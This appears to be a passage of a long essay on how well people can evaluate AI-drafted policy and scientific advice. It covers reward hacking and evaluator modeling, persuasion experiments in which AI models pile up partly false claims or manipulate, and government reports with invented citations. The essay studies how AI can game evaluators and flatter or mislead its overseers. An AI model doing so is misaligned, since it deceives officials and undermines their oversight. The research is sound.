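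Models can also respond to signs of how someone is evaluating them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this "evaluator modeling". It finds the most direct evidence in experiments that explicitly told a model about its training, so it is less clear how often models infer this without being told.

### Science has the same problem if approval is the test

The same problem arises in scientific work. If developers train a research AI on reviewers' ratings of its papers, it will learn to write papers that reviewers rate highly. Suppose reviewers catch nine in ten arithmetic slips but only one in ten missing comparisons. Training will remove most of the slips and leave most of the missing comparisons. Reviewers will then see fewer mistakes and may conclude that the research has improved more than it has.

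Developers can avoid this where they have a better test. A model rewarded when Lean accepts its proof gains nothing by persuading a human reviewer. But the test must also cover the whole task. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. Those tests had clear results but left much of the program unchecked. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the model's wrong programs misled people far less often, although this result comes from the same disputed study.

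Scientific work therefore stays easier to check than policy work only where developers use tests that don't depend on approval. For interpreting results or deciding which question to study next, developers may have little to train on except experts' opinions of the answer. A science AI trained on those opinions will learn a good deal about what referees approve of, though it may know less about voters than a policy AI does.

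### Overseeing an AI's reasoning teaches it about people

Keeping an AI ignorant of people also limits how they can oversee it. If people comment on how an AI reached its results, instead of judging the results alone, they may find bad reasoning behind a good result. But the AI can learn from those comments what its overseers notice and ignore. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the usual versions of several oversight proposals, including debate between AIs, include human models.

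Developers who want a science-only AI therefore have to choose between leaving its reasoning alone, which risks missing the moment when it starts to go wrong, and supervising the reasoning, which teaches the AI about them. How much that teaching matters depends on the AI's job. Comments on a physics AI's reasoning might supply most of what it ever learns about human judgement. A marketing AI has to know about people anyway, so the same comments would add very little.

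Policy work is much closer to marketing in this respect. An AI can't draft a good benefits rule without knowing how claimants and officials behave, so an office gains little by hiding its reviewers' habits from the AI. The case for supervising an AI's reasoning is stronger in policy work than in physics.

### Quick looks and long examinations

One pessimistic argument is that, of all the possible ten-page plans that would look good to a reader, only a small fraction are also good, because being good is a demanding extra condition. So an AI that searches for a plan that looks good will almost certainly find a bad one.

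This argument proves too much, because it applies equally to plans written by people, and most people who try to write a convincing plan don't produce convincing nonsense. Since a writer doesn't pick at random from all the documents that would pass, the quality of the plan depends on how the writer works and whether it is easier for that writer to do the job well or to fake it.

Whether it is easier to fool an evaluator than to do honest work probably depends on how long the evaluation lasts. If a minister will skim a plan for three minutes, fooling her is easier than solving the problem. If well-informed critics will spend months looking for flaws, a fake plan has to get past every one of those critics, and honest work may soon become the easier way to pass. The reading task Wen and colleagues used illustrates the difference. Their evaluators had three minutes per question, but were marked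 against answers from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages with no time limit.

Suppose ten critics examine each of the ministry's drafts, including the 480 misleading ones. Each critic has an independent 30% chance of finding the fatal flaw in a misleading draft, and none rejects a good one. Only about 14 of the 480 misleading drafts will survive, and 93% of the accepted drafts will be good. But if a third of the misleading drafts have flaws that none of the critics can see, about 169 will survive, and only 52% of the accepted drafts will be good. Adding more critics of the same kind would hardly change that percentage.

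Long evaluation therefore works best on flaws that somebody could find by looking, such as a contradiction between two clauses of a bill. Even the best critics may be unable to spot a wrong forecast of how many people will use the library next winter, because they may know no more about that than the writer does.

Politics has many motivated critics, and a controversial bill may spend months in committee while its opponents read every line. But few people will read a routine briefing that a minister gets one evening and acts on the next morning. AI drafting could reduce this scrutiny further if offices use the time it saves to produce more briefings, or increase it if they use that time to examine each one for longer.

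### An AI that isn't trained to please

Developers might also build an AI that has no reason to seek approval. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system called Scientist AI. The system's central part, according to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, would be a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

The predictor's training data would separate facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, from things people have said. If a minister claims that a tax cut will pay for itself, the data would record that the minister said so, and the predictor would estimate whether the claim is true. It would learn to give accurate probabilities instead of continuing the text as a person might.

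The training reward also couldn't depend on what happens after the predictor answers. Otherwise, the predictor could increase its reward by making its own forecasts come true. For example, it might forecast that nobody will use the overnight library, and the forecast might keep people away. LawZero wants to score the predictor only against a fixed set of data, so that influencing events never increases its reward.

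The predictor would suit some parts of a policy memo better than others. A council could ask for the probability that opening the library will halve the number of nights when shelters are full, and it would get a number without rhetoric. The council would still have to decide whether shelter matters more than roads, since the predictor has no values. Most councillors would also want reasons for the number. LawZero plans a separate component to explain the predictions in ordinary language, but councillors would then once again have an argument to judge.

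Scientist AI is still a proposal, and LawZero says some of its assumptions need testing. Even if it works as planned, the council would have few past cases for checking its forecasts about unusual policies.

### An AI as earnest as a human adviser

A less ambitious reply is that AI advisers only need to be as good as the human advisers they replace, who also learn what their ministers like to hear. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* argues that if AIs do their work earnestly, roughly as most people try to do their jobs, relying on them leaves us no worse off than relying on human researchers.

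The post suggests training AIs on questions where the graders have no strong opinions. For example, an AI might investigate how student loan policies affect university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal. Graders would assess how the AI responds to evidence and whether it identifies the main uncertainties. Developers could then test it on discoveries made after its training data ends. They hope an AI that learns good habits on these questions will keep them on harder ones that nobody can grade.

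The post also describes a possible failure, in which an AI might learn a great deal about whether to abolish the minimum wage and then tell politicians whatever fits the prevailing ideology. Because its training rewarded reasoning that looked good to people, it may keep seeking their approval by flattering them. The argument therefore applies only to AIs that start out roughly honest and stay that way as their work gets harder.

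Some readers of the post doubted that developers could tell whether an AI was sincere. They pointed out that an AI trained to look honest will look honest, and that there are many possibilities between a sincere adviser and a scheming one. One reader added that the worrying kind of bad work is hard to distinguish from good work.

Human advisers are flawed too, and the comparison with them is fair. But it moves the check from the memo to its author, and a minister has more ways to check a human author. She can ask former colleagues about an adviser, watch how he behaves when he has to give her bad news, and dismiss him if he turns out to be a flatterer. A human flatterer also misleads only her ministry, whereas an AI with the same habit could be advising most of the cabinet.

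## How far AI moves human judgement in experiments

An adviser that tells people what they want to hear does little harm if it changes nobody's mind. Researchers have measured how far AI changes people's minds in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. In nearly all of these experiments, they told the AI to persuade people of an assigned position, so the results apply more directly to advocacy than to policy advice.

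### Training, prompting and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 AI models about a political issue from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. In an average version of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's position than people who had no persuasive chat. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

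Post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from its main body of text, mattered more than the model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

They also did their own post-training, using a reward model trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. Across all the models, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, though the reward model added less than a point to the effect of the leading commercial ones.

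A model's instructions also affected how far it moved people. A model told to give people facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for one told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that political campaigners use, such as moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values), did worse than the simple instruction.

Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on these plus details such as age and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. An AI therefore doesn't need personal details about a particular minister to persuade her, because general knowledge of what persuades people achieves most of the effect. But these models had only a few facts about each participant, and an AI that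 has worked with the same official for a year might make better use of what it has learned.

### More claims, and more false ones

The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between versions of the experiment. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise.

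An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use information lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

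Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. In a short conversation, it would make about 22 claims, of which 30% (six or seven) would be inaccurate. The average was about six claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of accurate facts when prompted to produce more.

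This helps an evaluator slightly, because false claims are easier to catch when there are more of them. A clerk who looked up five of the 22 claims at random would have a better than four in five chance of finding at least one false claim, though she still wouldn't know whether the other 17 were true.

### AI against skilled persuaders

Those experiments mainly compared AI models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best in each group of skilled persuaders could win £1,000.

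| Human persuaders | Their experience or preparation | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

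Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they moved people by 9.7 points. This was the best human result, but the improvement was small enough to be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

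The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters.

The AI's lead was also smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. Knowledge therefore gave some protection, but not much. The more knowledgeable participants were only above average for a general sample, and a civil servant who has worked on pensions for 20 years knows far more than they did.

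In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

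### Volume and the time it takes to check

Much of the AI's advantage over a world-class debater came from how much information it could supply. The limits cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the tie under those limits suggests that the AI didn't argue better than the debater, sentence for sentence.

Evaluators have the least time to check arguments that make many factual claims. If a clerk needs ten minutes to look up each claim, 12 claims take two hours and 37 take more than six. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A long briefing poses the same problem. Its reader can slow down but still has to decide which of several hundred claims to look up.

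Participants couldn't tell the true claims from the false ones themselves. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one fact a particular reader cares about. People might also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart. An evaluator should worry most about the last one, because it would make a reader more confident without giving her better reason to be.

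Volume may not explain everything, either. The coaching experiment's figures suggest that the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Perhaps they chose their claims better, or did something else that the count doesn't capture. The limits also changed the length and speed of the AI's responses together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

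*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations in which an AI tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believe. When told to be brief, the AI wrote about half as many words and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, but it was no less effective. This result seems at first to contradict the idea that volume matters.

The two results are compatible, however. In the experiments with debaters, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 cost it 4.2 points. If the same relationship held for conspiracy theories, cutting it from 26.2 claims to 17.7 would cost about

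$$4.2\times\frac{\ln(26.2/17.7)}{\ln(37/12)}\approx 1.5\ \text{points}$$

The experiment with conspiracy theories could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so it would probably have missed a loss of this size.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Evaluators would be much safer if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it.

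In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was small enough to be chance. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the AI described supposedly classified documents and independent laboratory tests, the participant was 99% sure.

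OpenAI's standard version, with its safeguards in place, had similar effects. It raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against it.

If an AI can move people equally far in either direction, readers learn almost nothing about whether it is right from the fact that it changed their minds. Very large changes were some evidence that the AI was right, because in the first experiment 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when it argued against a conspiracy theory, and 8% did when it argued for one. But participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

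In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was still about as good at arguing against the theories, lowering belief by 11.2 points, but it raised belief by only 4.8 points when it argued for them. In about 15% of those conversations it failed to make the case at all, and it often began by supporting the theory and ended by arguing against it as it set out the facts.

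True claims had an advantage over false ones when the AI had to stick to the truth, but participants hadn't become any better at spotting falsehoods. An evaluator who doesn't know how an AI was instructed can't assume that it was under the same constraint.

Even the truthful AI persuaded some people of conspiracy theories. Its claims scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy when it argued for the theories, almost the same as when it argued against them. It seems to have misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The library memo could mislead readers in the same way if it left out the empty beds just over the town boundary.

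Telling an AI to be accurate may also protect people less in policy work than it did here. Many conspiracy theories have little true evidence to support them, so an honest advocate soon has nothing left to cite. But a mediocre housing scheme usually has many true facts in its favour, so an AI could fill a memo supporting it without saying anything inaccurate.

After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Participants' belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. In policy work, by contrast, officials aren't usually told when a memo has misled them.

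The same methods can do a lot of good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

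The 2026 follow-up removed one feature of the conversations at a time to find the reason. The AI normally reduced belief by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told it to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no clear difference, and neither did warning people that the AI would try to change their minds. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion.

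These results partly support the psychologists who argue that people aren't gullible. Participants changed their minds in response to evidence and mostly ignored attempts to persuade them without it. But they couldn't check the evidence during the conversation, so invented evidence worked about as well as real evidence.

### Manipulation in policy, finance and health

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the effect of tricks that a reader might watch for to protect herself, such as scare stories or attempts to make her feel guilty. They ran experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model.

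Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. Some read a set of cards that favoured one side. Others talked to an AI that had a hidden goal of persuading them and instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group talked to an AI that the researchers had told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

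In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the replies from the AI told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other AI. Both AIs changed policy opinions more than the cards did, but the difference between the two AIs was not significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs, and attacks on other groups with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the AI may have used fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

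A polite AI with a hidden goal swayed people about as well as one that used every listed manipulation tactic. An evaluator who looks only for obvious manipulation may therefore miss most of what could sway her.

The AI had the most influence on investment choices, less on policy opinions and the least on supplement choices. On one measure, the AI without manipulative instructions did worse than the supplement cards. But the comparison across topics is rough. The supplement cards, written as focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive, which made the AI look weaker. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious.

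Results in India differed from those in the US and UK on nearly every measure. A government that wants to know how an AI affects its own officials can't assume that a result about British adults choosing a fund, or even American adults considering a policy, will apply to them.

### Disagreements over what to measure

Most of these studies measured persuasion by asking people their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured whether people acted. AI models talked to 14,779 UK adults about causes such as nuclear disarmament and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign.

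Different versions of the AI did best at changing opinions and at winning signatures. Telling the AI to use information was among the best ways to change opinions, but it won fewer signatures than any of the seven other strategies tested, which included helping people plan how they would sign and asking them for small commitments first. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, and won signatures mainly from existing supporters.

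The researchers found no correlation between the two effects. They compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result matters for evaluators because approving a draft is an action. A minister who already likes a policy may sign it because a memo makes signing feel like the next step, even if the memo contains no new facts. Measures of opinion would miss that kind of influence.

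Researchers also use automated tests, in which a model tries to persuade another AI or an AI judges its writing. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine such tests on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For the five most advanced models alone, the average was zero.

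This is partly because the tests measure willingness as well as ability. In one test, each model had to write paragraphs arguing for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol got a low score because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for a typical model. A model that could mislead people very well can therefore score low if it usually declines to.

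The tests of honest argument agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.56, while the tests of manipulation hardly agreed. With so few tests, the difference may be due to chance. None of the tests involved human readers, so they can't measure how strongly a model would affect an official. But a ministry that chose an AI for its low persuasion score would need to know which test produced the score and whether the model had refused to take part.

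### Paid participants and officials

Most participants in the human experiments were paid members of the public who chatted with a stranger for about ten minutes and had little or nothing at stake. An official reviewing a memo may have several days, colleagues who know the subject, and a career that could suffer if the policy fails. This should make her harder to mislead, though the experiments can't show by how much.

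The experiments also measured how far people's views moved, not whether their judgement got worse. Someone who moves 12 points towards a policy after hearing good evidence may be judging it better than before. Most of the political issues had no right answer to compare people's views with. The conspiracy experiments come closer to measuring error, but nobody asked those participants to decide whether a document was good enough to act on.

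A memo also isn't a conversation, but written messages keep most of the persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points. When Costello and colleagues replaced their conversation with a single message that addressed the participant's own reasons, the message kept about 79% of the effect. An official who asks the AI questions about its draft is also having a conversation with it.

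The effect fades over months, which is more reassuring for some decisions than for others. A voter who talks to an AI in spring may have largely returned to her old opinion by an autumn election. But a minister who reads a briefing in the evening and signs the next morning decides while the effect is close to its strongest, and her decision still stands after the effect fades.

Participants usually heard only one side. The correction experiment suggests that a good reply can undo the effect of a misleading argument, but there may be nobody to give that reply when the decision is routine.

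## Which errors reviewers find in AI-drafted policy documents

Government documents often have more reviewers than the messages in persuasion experiments. Suppose a ministry used AI to draft the ten-day birth certificate rule for disability claimants, and the draft estimates that the rule will prevent £40 million of fraud a year, citing a study in a footnote. Several groups may read the draft before or after the rule takes effect, and each can catch different faults.

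| Stage | A fault it can catch | A fault that could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Author reads the draft | The minister asked for 30 days, not ten | The author has never opened the study in the footnote |
| Citation check | The study does not exist | The study is real, but it covers one unusual city |
| Legal review | The ministry has no power to demand original documents | The rule is lawful but won't reduce fraud |
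| Economic review | The £40 million leaves out the cost of handling the post | Nobody knows how many honest claimants will give up |
| Public consultation | A replacement certificate takes three weeks to arrive | The people worst affected never hear about the consultation |
| Minister's decision | The saving isn't worth the hardship | The estimated saving is far too high |
| Court | The ministry gave no reason for choosing ten days | The ministry gave adequate reasons for a rule that works badly |

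Few documents go through all of this. Since 2025, several governments have had to correct or withdraw documents with faults that probably came from AI, and in some cases good records show who noticed the faults.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Emails that DEWR later released show that on 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues" in the draft. Nine were broken web links and three were problems with page numbers.

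In a much worse error, Deloitte's final report cited a nonexistent book about the welfare system in six footnotes. The footnotes gave an author, publisher and page numbers but no web link, so a check for broken links could not have caught them.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the book when he read the published report. Its supposed author was Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, but the book's title was outside her field. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Rudge knew at once that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret".

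A journalist asked DEWR about this and other references on 22 August, seven weeks after Deloitte delivered its report on a welfare system. DEWR demanded an explanation by the end of the day, and Deloitte replied that evening that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation from a federal court judge on who has to prove that a welfare debt is owed. Deloitte's hurried review had missed that this quotation was invented. The report attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

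DEWR staff also checked each reference and marked it as accurate or in need of review. They wrote notes such as "Unable to locate the paper" beside some entries and corrected misspelt names and wrong dates in others. Nearly all of these were clear-cut errors that anyone with time and a library catalogue could confirm.

A less clear-cut complaint concerned an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, which Deloitte had cited under the wrong title to support building the computer system from flexible modules. The academic who had contacted the journalist objected that the article argues against the kind of system Deloitte was using it to justify. Deloitte admitted that the title was wrong but called the conflict over the argument "largely academic" and misguided. To settle that dispute, a reviewer would have to read the article and understand the proposed design. In their notes on the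 footnote, DEWR staff recorded only that they couldn't find an article with the title Deloitte had given.

In September, DEWR complained that Deloitte had told another department that it used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, but had not told DEWR that this probably caused the errors. DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use AI only to analyse computer code. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, and Deloitte agreed. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. The case is better evidence about how people check references than about how they check AI-written advice, because none of this shows that an AI wrote the recommendations.

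### Faults that take more work to find

In May 2025, the US government published a report on children's health by its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission. Reporters soon found that seven of its more than 500 sources did not seem to exist (NOTUS, *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, 2025). One of these, a study on asthma drugs, was easy to find because a search for its exact title returned only the MAHA report.

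Other errors were harder to find. The report cited a real study as evidence that screens affect children's sleep, but the participants were college students. It also cited a review as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review did not cover therapy. A reader could find both errors by opening the papers, but not by checking only that they existed.

Harold Farber, the supposed author of the missing asthma study, had done similar research on children in one Texas insurance programme, using data from 2011 to 2015. He told the reporters that even if the report had cited this research correctly, applying it to the whole country in 2025 would have been a "tremendous leap of faith". An evaluator could read Farber's real paper, confirm every number and still miss this problem unless she knew that care in one programme may differ from care elsewhere.

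The reporters found much of this by contacting the researchers named in the footnotes. Researchers know what their own studies can support better than most readers do, and asking them takes only an email. But this check covers only the claims that have a source, and researchers can be wrong about how far their own work applies.

The White House replaced all seven missing sources in the MAHA report within hours. *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025) reports that the corrections introduced new errors, and that several researchers whose studies were correctly named said their work didn't support the report's conclusions. The government would not say whether its staff had used AI, but *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) notes that the Washington Post found dozens of footnotes with an "oaicite" marker, a trace of citations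 generated with OpenAI's software.

### A draft that South Africa's Cabinet had approved

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March and 1 April 2026 (African News Agency, 2026), and the government published it for public comment on 10 April. The news site News24 then found that some of the draft's academic sources were fictitious. On 26 April, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced that he was withdrawing the draft. He called unverified AI-generated citations the most plausible explanation (Peyton, 2026).

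Ministers in a Cabinet meeting mostly discuss what a policy would do, and presumably assume that someone else has checked the footnotes. According to George, at least six of the 67 academic citations in this case were fabricated. At five minutes each, an official could have looked up all 67 in less than six hours.

Even a spot check of ten random citations would have given the official about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six fakes. In the MAHA report, where fakes were a much smaller share of the citations, the same check would have had only about a 13% chance of finding one.

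Publishing the draft for comment gave outsiders time to find the fault before the policy took effect. Even so, by June the department had suspended two officials while it investigated, and it did not plan to publish a new draft for comment until January 2027, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

### Whether the references mattered

Deloitte, the US government and the South African department all first argued that the bad references didn't affect the substance. Deloitte still stood by its findings. A US health department spokesperson told NOTUS that the substance of the MAHA report "remains the same". The South African department made the same argument (African Insider, 2026), but Malatsi rejected it when he withdrew the draft.

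The defence can be true. Deloitte's reviewers had examined computer code and interviewed people, and a fault they found in the code would still be a fault even if none of the law books cited in the footnotes existed. Anyone could check that finding by looking at the code.

But if a report's conclusions don't depend on its references, the references are little reason to believe the conclusions. When Deloitte first corrected the six footnotes to the invented book, it cited the same real book chapter in all six, although the originals had cited several different pages. The White House replaced five of the seven missing sources in the MAHA report with completely different ones. Deloitte and the White House both kept their claims and looked for other sources to cite. An evaluator who took the original footnotes as a sign that somebody had reasoned from evidence to conclusion would have been misled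 about how the document was written, even where the conclusion was right.

### What a court can test

Courts sometimes decide whether a government's evidence was good enough. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled funding for more than 50 programmes that taught young people how to prevent pregnancy and infections. It also rewrote the rules for new grants to emphasise abstinence. Two counties and two nonprofit groups sued in July (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*). On 19 August, federal judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy until the court makes a final ruling (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

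Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* that, of seven articles that HHS had cited, two seemed to be invented and three were not in the journals named. In his written opinion, the judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", though this doesn't establish that HHS used AI.

The policy would have failed even with better references, because its argument was missing a step. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes another part of the opinion, in which the judge wrote that abstinence-only teaching might suit some age groups or communities. But HHS had given no explanation or evidence for requiring it everywhere. Looking up the seven articles would not have revealed this omission.

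The judge left the choice of policy to the government. Langreo quotes him saying that the administration was entitled to its own views on how to reduce teenage pregnancy, and even on whether it was worth preventing. But it could not impose conditions that Congress had not intended or that were unreasonable or unexplained. Such a court tests whether an agency acted within its powers and gave adequate reasons. An AI that gets better at writing plausible reasons could help a weak policy pass that test.

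Courts also act late, and only when somebody brings a case. The judge did not restore the grants that HHS had cancelled in June, because a different court probably had jurisdiction over that question.

### Letters that nobody has to review

Advocacy usually gets much less scrutiny than government policy. A campaign can email a legislator without legal or economic review, and the legislator's staff may spend only a minute on each message.

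In a 2020 field experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent about 7,000 US state legislators more than 32,000 emails, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators were only about two percentage points less likely to reply to the AI-written emails.

The experiment used GPT-3 and is mainly of historical interest now, since current models write much better. It also measured replies, and an office may politely answer a letter it finds unconvincing. It did show early on that a legislator couldn't treat many competent letters as proof that many constituents had taken the trouble to write.

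### Why the known cases involve invented sources

The best-documented failures all involve sources that don't exist. Invented sources are unusually easy to prove, so these cases don't show that they are the most common fault in AI-drafted policy. A reporter can show that a book doesn't exist without taking a side on the policy, and the government can hardly dispute this. An adviser who picks a flattering comparison can defend it as a matter of judgement, and the dispute may never become a news story.

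These cases also don't show whether people catch more errors in policy drafts than in scientific papers. The BMJ's reviewers missed most of the errors that researchers had planted, but nobody knows how many errors the readers of these government documents missed. For a fair comparison, researchers would plant the same kinds of errors, such as an invented source and a missing comparison group, in a scientific paper and a policy memo, then give readers with similar expertise the same amount of time to find them.

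The cases partly support the view that policy work is easy to check. Rudge found the fake book quickly and without a laboratory, and the reporters needed only a search engine and email. But Rudge recognised the fake because he knew the supposed author's field. An official without that knowledge could have read the same footnote several times without suspecting anything.

Invented sources may also have given people a reason to look for other faults. The complaint about how Deloitte's report used Carney's article came from the same enquiry that exposed the report's imaginary book. Reporters who found that the MAHA report cited nonexistent studies also found real studies that it misinterpreted.

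Invented citations may become a rarer warning sign. George describes research in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%. A later study found that GPT-4o still invented about one in five, and did worse on specialised topics. These models are all old, and an AI that can search for and open papers should be less likely to invent them. But if an AI cites only real papers and still misuses some of them, a reader like Rudge will have less reason to start checking.

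### Two memos from one trial

The hardest fault to catch is a misleading selection of true facts. A Swedish trial of AI support for reading mammograms is a good example, because its results are strong enough to take seriously and still leave room for disagreement about what to do. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Suppose an adviser in another country sends the health minister this memo:

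> In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common. We should adopt AI-supported screening nationally.

Another adviser could use the same trial to write this one:

> In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, AI support did not significantly reduce the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. Even with AI, screening missed almost one cancer in five. The trial took place in only one country. We should not adopt AI-supported screening nationally on this evidence.

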